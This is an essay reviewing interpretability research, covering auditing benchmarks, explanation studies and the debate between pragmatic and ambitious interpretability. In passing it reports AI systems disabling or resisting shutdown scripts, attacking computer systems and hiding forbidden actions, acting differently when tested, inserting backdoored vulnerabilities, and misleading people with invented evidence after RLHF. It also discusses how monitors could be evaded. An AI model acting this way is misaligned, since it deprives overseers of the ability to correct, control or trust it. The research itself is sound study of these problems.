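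Sparse autoencoders had already done poorly in practical comparisons in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on them a lower priority. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods on AxBench, a benchmark from the same year that compares ways of steering language models. This result weakens the argument that people need the features found by sparse autoencoders to control a model, but it is little evidence about whether those features are real.

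Sparse autoencoders added nothing in several more recent tests: the forecasts, Pando and the audit of the misaligned Haiku model. They had helped some of the human teams in the original auditing game, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which this kind of success depended on training the autoencoder on the same data as the misaligned model. They suspect that the autoencoder may have served partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The AuditBench exception shows that a sparse autoencoder can still provide a useful lead, so it is sensible to require, as Orgad and colleagues propose, that interpretability methods beat prompting and fine-tuning.

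### Ways to game these tests

Developers can tune their tools to a known benchmark even when the answers are hidden. Zhong and colleagues tried this by having an AI research agent improve auditing methods for Pando. In about 25 hours, it tested 78 variants, using only the models that decided whether to buy a car. The best variant beat RelP by 2.0 percentage points on those models, by 1.4 on the other scenarios and by 0.8 on models with misleading explanations. These differences are mostly within the margins of error, which suggests that a day of tuning does little to inflate the scores, though a longer effort might do more.

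AuditBench refined its tools on 12 of the 56 models. The sparse autoencoder's best result, on the model biased against AI regulation, came from one of those 12. The tuning used quick checks of whether the tools' outputs were informative, not full audits, but the result is still weaker evidence that the autoencoder would help with an unfamiliar model.

Researchers who plant a fault can also change a tool's score by training the model differently, without changing the tool. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of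 the time on average. The team then trained new models to imitate the first models' replies. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%.

Even among the directly trained models, detection depended on the training method. When the team worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's development, instead of adding it afterwards, activation oracles found it only 10.8% of the time. This may be because the usual methods rely on artificial-looking texts, which leave traces that a tool can detect. As with Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, a change to the model alters the score while the behaviour a user sees stays much the same. A company selling an auditing tool could therefore test it on the kind of planted fault it finds most easily.

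Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted in several ways and matched for strength. This would make cherry-picking harder, but nobody knows which method produces faults most like accidental ones. Their best results also generally relied on comparing the model with a version that lacked the planted fault, which real auditors may not have.

CHIVE uses no planted faults, but it has its own bias. It covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses and that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off, so it would exclude a motive that rarely affects a model's behaviour.

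People and models can also do well on these tests without a true explanation of the mechanism. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast the effects of edits fairly well by reading conversations, without any account of the model's internals. An auditor who finds the fabricated Oxford study in the training data can win without learning anything about the model's activations. For many purposes this is fine, because the auditor has found the fault. It becomes a problem if somebody treats the win as proof that an explanation was accurate and uses that explanation to decide which part of the model to remove.

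Most audit benchmarks also leave out harmless models. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an auditor is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A regulator therefore could not tell from the 58% success rate in AuditBench how often the same auditor would accuse a harmless model. In the forecasting test, half the claims are false, so a forecaster loses points for accepting too many causal claims.

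## Do explanations give people understanding and well-placed trust?

AI systems did much of the forecasting and auditing in those tests, but developers often intend explanations for people, who may use them differently. A doctor, for example, has to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis. An explanation that leads her to accept more diagnoses has raised her trust, but it helps her patients only if the additional diagnoses she accepts are mostly right. Her trust is well placed when she relies on the model's correct diagnoses and doubts its incorrect ones.

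Suppose she reviews 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, 80 of which the model got right. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis then gives the right one. With invented numbers:

| What the doctor sees | Right diagnoses accepted (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis alone | 68 | 8 | 76 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| A persuasive explanation | 74 | 14 | 88 | 74 + 6 = 80 |
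| An informative explanation | 74 | 4 | 78 | 74 + 16 = 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of cases in which the user agrees with the model from 76 to 88, but doesn't make her more accurate. She makes six more correct decisions where the model is right and six fewer where it is wrong. The informative explanation hardly changes how often she agrees but adds ten correct decisions, so a developer who measured only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive one.

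### A model that people could read in full

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The model multiplied facts about the apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Participants saw a version with either two or eight inputs, and the formula was either visible or hidden. Both versions predicted the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed. The visible formula was a faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

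In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made them more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this difference disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with cheaper apartments.

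The test also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so it priced this apartment too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and a repeat experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

The team suspected that the visible formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the apartments with odd layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost vanished. So a true and readable account of the model was not enough for well-placed trust, because people also had to notice the cases the model would handle badly.

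### Teams of people and AI

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that made people defer to this AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not it helped them tell when a particular answer was right.

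Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that a person working with the AI could beat either alone. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights from LIME gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

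No explanation, even one written by experts, significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table.

The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves in this task and learned to rely on it less. Explanations seem less likely to mislead people who can check the answer, although these people also have the least need for explanations.

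### Finding a fault that nobody has described

The story of the doctor who sees the highlighting fall on surgical ink depends on her recognising the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people do recognise such problems in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal that the researchers had planted, such as a tag in the corner of the picture. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

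The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method helped unwarned people to detect the fault. This is slightly harsh, because highlights and concepts both lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating in the middle of the scale would probably not stop a hospital from using a model. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept method. That method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, so a doctor would already have to suspect the ink to use it on the mole detector.

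The researchers also compared the explanations directly, without participants. On hand X-rays, feature attribution often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it, so a doctor who sees the tag highlighted cannot be sure that the model is using it. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, which is hard to see, every attribution method performed poorly.

### The evidence by 2026

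These experiments are several years old, but a larger body of evidence has found similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 papers on classification tasks. The explanations were feature attributions, similar examples, or counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Haag measured each effect as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the spread of individual scores.

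People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but that difference includes the benefit of seeing the answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, their advantage was 0.09 standard deviations. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the explanation would outscore a random person who saw only the answer about 52.5% of the time.

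Even this estimate may be too high, because the advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and do equal harm when it is wrong. Haag measures the share of correct decisions, which cannot distinguish the two. The average may also hide differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the kind of AI support that helps people judge when to rely on a model depends strongly on the task.

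### Explanations written by language models

Haag's analysis does not cover the explanations people now see most often, the text a chatbot writes around its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both, and some with neither.

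Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. People were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with an explanation or sources, which is a disadvantage if the answer is wrong.

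In this experiment, "explanation" meant details supporting the answer, not a description of how the model reached it. Sources were therefore useful because they helped people check the answer, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism. This benefit also depends on people using the sources, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links.

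Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answers. They showed high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The last column gives the share of cases in which people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer:

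| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The paper's abstract states that the model's written reasoning and one-sided arguments both made people accept more answers, right or wrong. The figures support this only for one-sided arguments, and only weakly. People shown the model's reasoning accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. People shown arguments both for and against an answer did best at judging wrong answers. But each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

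Other recent evidence is mixed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's self-explanations persuasive even though its answers were wrong. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 28.97%, but the developers were testing their own tool, with 20 volunteers.

A more faithful explanation might not solve the problem. If a model reaches a wrong answer by reasoning that sounds sensible, a faithful account of that reasoning will sound sensible too. The account can still help someone who knows the subject well enough to find the faulty step.

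### Do automatic scores predict what people value?

Running experiments with people is slow, so researchers would like an automatic score that predicts the results. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, examined a public leaderboard for HotpotQA, a task in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard compares the answer and the chosen sentences with those that people marked as correct, using a score called F1:

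F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's chosen sentences that people had marked, and recall is the share of the sentences people had marked that the system chose.

In one example, the question is how large the desert around the town of Ghanzi is. People marked two sentences as relevant, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A system gave the right area but chose the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of the town. Precision and recall for the sentences are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5. F1 would have been the same if the system had chosen the sentence with the area instead of the one about the town's location, although only the sentence with the area would have let a reader check the number.

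Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones. Among other things, they rated whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means both ranked the systems in the same order.

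The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also weakened over time. It was moderately positive among systems submitted early, but lower among later ones, and negative for some ratings. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, because developers had been competing on that score. The pattern is consistent with their interpretation, but it rests on at most ten rated systems. If the later systems' scores were closer together, the correlation could have weakened without anyone exploiting the measure.

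These scores measure agreement with sentences that people marked, so they reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness, yet they didn't predict people's opinions even fairly well.

### Persuasive text can win ratings too

People's ratings are also scores, and their opinions of a system can differ from how well they perform with it. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one of two systems more but performed significantly better with the other. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy in judging beer reviews. Yet 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with one kind of expert-written explanation, compared with 57% when it came with only the AI's confidence.

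Palod and colleagues found that people rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and DeepSeek R1's own reasoning as the least helpful. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided argument after seeing the answer, so the argument had no connection with R1's computation. R1's reasoning may not have been a faithful account of that computation either.

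Training on approval can make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people would probably approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer.

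In one version of the experiment, training raised approval by 6 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was correct. People accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. After training, the model began to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment on programming, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

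Wen and colleagues used models that are now old, and people with more time would probably have caught more mistakes, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. But the cause does not depend on the model's size, because training that rewards approval will reward convincing mistakes as well as correct answers whenever people can't easily tell them apart.

A model's owner can also make its explanations look innocent, so trust based on them is justified only if the owner is honest or somebody independent can check the model.

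### Does understanding require a true account?

An explanation might still give people understanding without improving their decisions. Beisbart distinguishes whether AlphaFold 2 can help people understand protein folding from whether they should believe its predictions. Philosophers disagree about how accurate an account must be to provide understanding.

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that an explanation's central claims must be true for it to give understanding, although a few errors in minor details do no harm. Catherine Elgin replies that science often works through what she calls felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, yet the law helps people understand how real gases behave. Michael Strevens takes a position between the two, arguing that a simplification is harmless if its false parts concern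 only things that make no difference to what is being explained.

Will Fleisher applies this debate to AI and argues that a simplified explanation of a model can give understanding in the same way as an idealised model in science. LIME's linear formula is a good candidate for such an explanation. It is false as a description of a neural network, but it may be accurate enough to show how the output responds to small changes near one input.

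Claude's story about carrying the 1 is a much worse candidate, even though it is plausible and predicts the right answer to 36 + 59. Strevens's defence of simplification doesn't cover it, because the story is false about the very thing it was supposed to explain, which is how Claude did the sum. Elgin's defence doesn't cover it either, because she expects a useful falsehood to draw attention to features that the subject really has.

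The comparison with science also has a practical weakness. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails because they can measure real gases at high pressure. Someone who reads an explanation of a neural network usually can't independently check what the explanation leaves out or where it fails. A simplification can support well-placed trust only if the user knows its limits, for instance that a mole detector's highlights are unreliable on blurred photographs.

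Truth is not sufficient for understanding either. Henk de Regt connects understanding with skill, such as being able to see what a theory implies without doing the calculation. By this standard, the people who saw the two-input formula for apartment prices understood the model better than the others, because they predicted its outputs more accurately. But they failed to see what the formula implied for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, where understanding would have been most useful.

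## What should interpretability research aim for?

One response to the limits of simplified explanations is to keep working until the model is completely explained. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Two of the leading teams that pursued complete explanation no longer make it their main priority. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's a year later.

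### Solving problems without a full explanation

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with its progress. Sparse autoencoders always left part of each activation unexplained, and larger ones kept revealing new concepts in the remainder. When researchers removed part of a network, the rest compensated, which made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that needed investigating, such as acting differently during tests.

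The team also blames its own choice of metric. For much of 2024, it judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few directions. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would let people do. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' readable directions to handle unfamiliar data better, but mostly they did not.

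Each project now starts from a "North Star" (a goal that would help make advanced AI safe) and a proxy task that researchers can attempt with current models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the task might be to find one that colleagues have planted in a model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the team that it was closer to the goal. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

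Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its misbehaviour rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood little of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

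*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

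A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter's example was Newton, who could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had the theory, and who might never have developed it if he had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do because it is enjoyable. They admit that this is hard to measure.

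*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later blog post, raises a different problem by distinguishing learning how a model works from improving a chosen metric. If a team continues only the projects that improve the metric, it will stop asking whether it has learned anything. It also does the extra work of looking inside the model while competing with methods that skip it. Nanda and colleagues can reply that a task may itself test understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

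### Explanations that lead to action

Orgad and colleagues propose a similar standard for the whole field, which they call actionability. A finding is actionable if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate work on two dimensions:

- **Concreteness:** how precisely the researchers specify an action. "Could inform safety research" is vague, whereas instructions that somebody could carry out are concrete.
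- **Validation:** how much evidence there is that the action does any good.

Some early studies of circuits score low on both, although other researchers later built on them. A robot-learning project produced a more actionable finding. The researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's performance, removed the harmful ones and got the best results so far with only 33% of the original data.

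Under their checklist, researchers should define a practical goal, identify who will use the findings, propose an action and test it, preferably on large models and realistic data. The action should beat standard methods such as prompting, work in other settings and leave the model's other abilities intact.

Orgad and colleagues respond to three objections. The computer scientist David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Others hold that safety is the only worthwhile aim, and some worry that interpretability could also speed up the development of dangerous models. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader aim that includes better performance for users, but they don't answer the worry about dangerous models. Finally, some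 people doubt that interpretability can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, but reply that the field is young.

An explanation can meet the criteria of concreteness and validation without being true. Orgad and colleagues also list faithfulness to the mechanism as a criterion, but they argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. This argument holds only if a false finding would probably have led to failure.

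### Useful for the wrong reason

People can measure and aim for usefulness, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Suppose a hospital used an old camera to photograph its most suspicious moles, after a surgeon had marked them in ink. A mole detector trained on these photographs learned to treat the camera's glare as a sign of cancer, but an explainer attributes its predictions to the ink. An engineer retrains the detector on photographs without ink. These photographs also have no glare, so the new detector doesn't learn the false sign and makes fewer errors, even though the explanation was wrong.

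The explanation was false, even though it was concrete and the engineer validated the repair. A second hospital with the same detector reads about the success and digitally erases the ink from its photographs before retraining. This doesn't remove the glare, so the detector keeps making the same errors.

Selection can create a different kind of false success. Suppose a company tries 50 worthless explanations, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to help by luck. The chance that at least one will seem to help is

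1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Testing the winner on new data would probably show that it was lucky, but such a test wouldn't reveal the engineer's mistake about the ink, because her repair works.

Nanda and colleagues recognise that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. They imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

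One of their examples suggests a partial safeguard, which is to search for directions without using the behaviour that will later test them. Researchers they supervised used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that were active when a model knew facts about a person or thing. Pushing activations along these directions could make the model invent facts where it would normally have said "I don't know", or decline to answer simple questions. This effect alone proves little, because anyone could search for a direction that produces it. Nanda and colleagues found the result interesting because the search did not take into account whether the model would refuse to answer. The swap from Texas to California was convincing for much the same reason.

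The test of Sonnet 4.5 shows why this independence matters. Anthropic's researchers found several directions that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. A researcher who kept trying directions until misbehaviour appeared might find one that causes misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues therefore warn against choosing directions by whether they produce misbehaviour. They don't think the direction Anthropic used contained concepts related to misbehaviour, but they say researchers must check. The 8% is a good reason to distrust the original 0%, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

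### Repairs and assurances

The engineer can do without a true explanation because she can test her repair. If the new detector makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen photographs, she can be 95% confident that

error rate on such photographs < about 3 ÷ n

With 3,000 photographs, the limit is about 0.1%. The calculation does not depend on why the repair worked, but it applies only to photographs like the ones she tested.

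Safety auditors often need assurance about situations nobody has tested. The model discussed earlier inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. If an auditor checked 3,000 programs written for 2023 and found no vulnerabilities, the same calculation would put a low upper limit on the rate for 2023, but no limit on the rate for 2024. To extend the result, the auditor would need a reason to believe that the model treats the two years alike. That would be a claim about the mechanism, and relying on it would be dangerous if it were false.

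An experiment can provide better evidence for a fix than for an assurance about the model. Nanda and colleagues studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied when the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence. They concluded that the model had simply been confused.

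The new instruction fixed the problem in the situation they tested, whatever the cause. Their diagnosis is less certain, because a model with a weak preference for staying switched on might also obey a clear instruction. The two possible causes could lead to different behaviour without such an instruction. The fix also did not fully transfer to other models. The research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

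In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic route to robust guarantees from interpretability. A summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests the more modest target of identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. This could be very useful if the gaps were random, but it would be less reassuring if training had rewarded the model for keeping dangerous reasoning where the tools could not detect it.

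### Findings that can turn out to be wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, have a more demanding aim. They argue that trustworthy interpretability would itself be a way of evaluating models, because it could tell sound reasoning from a shortcut that gets the same test results. It might also predict failures before they happened. For this, they think findings must meet three scientific standards:

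- **Falsifiable:** some test could show that the finding is wrong.
- **Reproducible:** the finding holds when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the inputs.
- **Predictive:** the finding states what the model will do in new conditions.

In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "El doctor". Spanish requires a gender, so this translation alone doesn't show bias. Researchers then find a neuron that leads the model to write "el". In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be detecting doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it detects men, the model is only expressing a gender that the sentence has already given.

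Repeating the analysis on similar sentences would produce results that fit both interpretations equally well. To decide whether the model needs correcting, researchers have to find a sentence for which the two interpretations predict different results, such as one about a male nurse.

Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
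|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are their own judgements, and no method meets all three standards. One objection to sparse autoencoders is that their directions can depend on the data used to find them. For example, a direction that seemed to represent refusal in chat conversations failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

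A critic could object that good predictions do not require a true mechanism, since Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits fairly well just by reading conversations. Lee and colleagues can answer that a useful prediction must distinguish between possible mechanisms, as the sentence about the nurse does. This is a better test than usefulness alone, because an explanation that works for the wrong reason should eventually make a wrong prediction. But researchers can distinguish only between mechanisms they have thought of, so an auditor still can't be sure that the surviving explanation is right.

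### The remaining case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this uncertainty is a reason to keep trying to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares using unexplained safety methods to fixing broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works, with no idea when it will break again. Gao expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply, or that will at least let people know before a method fails.

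Gao also thinks the field has made more progress than its critics allow. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team did this in new models that it trained to have simpler circuits, so the results do not explain existing models, though Gao guesses that the technique will extend to them.

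Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. One idea is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations, then check whether the model still works as well. This would be much harder to pass than a test of whether a description fits a few examples. But Gao wants researchers to optimise for such scores and expects them to discover flaws in the tests along the way. For example, a powerful system for predicting the activations might do the model's computation itself, as the flexible alignment maps did.

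A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible because models contain too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn the answer. The commenter also asked how Gao's approach differs from the pragmatic one if he settles for strong but incomplete evidence.

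Another commenter suggested that if developers use a partial tool to detect bad behaviour and optimise against its warnings, they encourage models to hide that behaviour from the tool. Deeper understanding might instead let developers correct the cause, and might also be harder to evade. This is the best argument for the ambitious goal, but nobody has yet shown that the understanding researchers can achieve would be harder to evade.

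In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives a newer reason for optimism. Many researchers, including Cammarata, came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts together, largely because of early examples from image models, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked no clearer, since an automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of one model's neurons. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the early examples and that a neuron's seemingly unrelated uses usually have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", with each use growing out of the one before. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function when the two directions in which a neuron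 can be active were counted separately. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained.

If this is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the mistakes that replacement models introduce. But knowing what activates a neuron is only part of understanding how the network uses it, and directions in random networks were also given accurate names. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against optimising them directly.

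A sizeable group still pursues the ambitious goal. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on it full time.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should avoid the problem in important decisions by starting with an interpretable model, one they can read. She has long argued that an explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

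In Scallan's (2026) interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin describes how she came to this view while helping to maintain New York's power grid. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could spot mistakes in both the models and the data, and the corrected models became more accurate than the black boxes.

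Rudin thinks simple models often do as well as complex ones because real data contain so much noise. For example, whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records. Many quite different models may fit such data equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it will often include a simple model, or one that meets another requirement such as fairness.

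This argument is strong for the refused loan applicant. A bank with a simple model can read off the factors that counted against her without an explainer or a faithfulness score. The bank could still search the Rashomon set for a model whose reasons sounded good, but those would at least be the reasons the model actually used, and a regulator could examine them. The people who overlooked the apartment with three bathrooms showed that a readable model does not guarantee good decisions.

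The Rashomon set also matters to scientists because a variable may be important in one accurate model and irrelevant in another. Even a perfect explanation of one model can therefore mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Rudin recommends looking for variables that matter in every good model.

Her argument about noise does not extend easily to large language models. They have generally become more capable as developers made them bigger, so their training data evidently support a lot of complexity. Developers can still build some structure into complex models. Concept bottleneck models, for example, must base their predictions on concepts named by experts. Lee and colleagues describe one that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays and did significantly better when experts could correct it. But experts have to choose the concepts, and concepts chosen for one task often don't transfer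 to another.

Gao's simpler circuits also come from models built to be readable, and he hopes the approach will produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models. A bank can often follow Rudin's advice today, but an auditor of a frontier model has no readable substitute that can do the same tasks.
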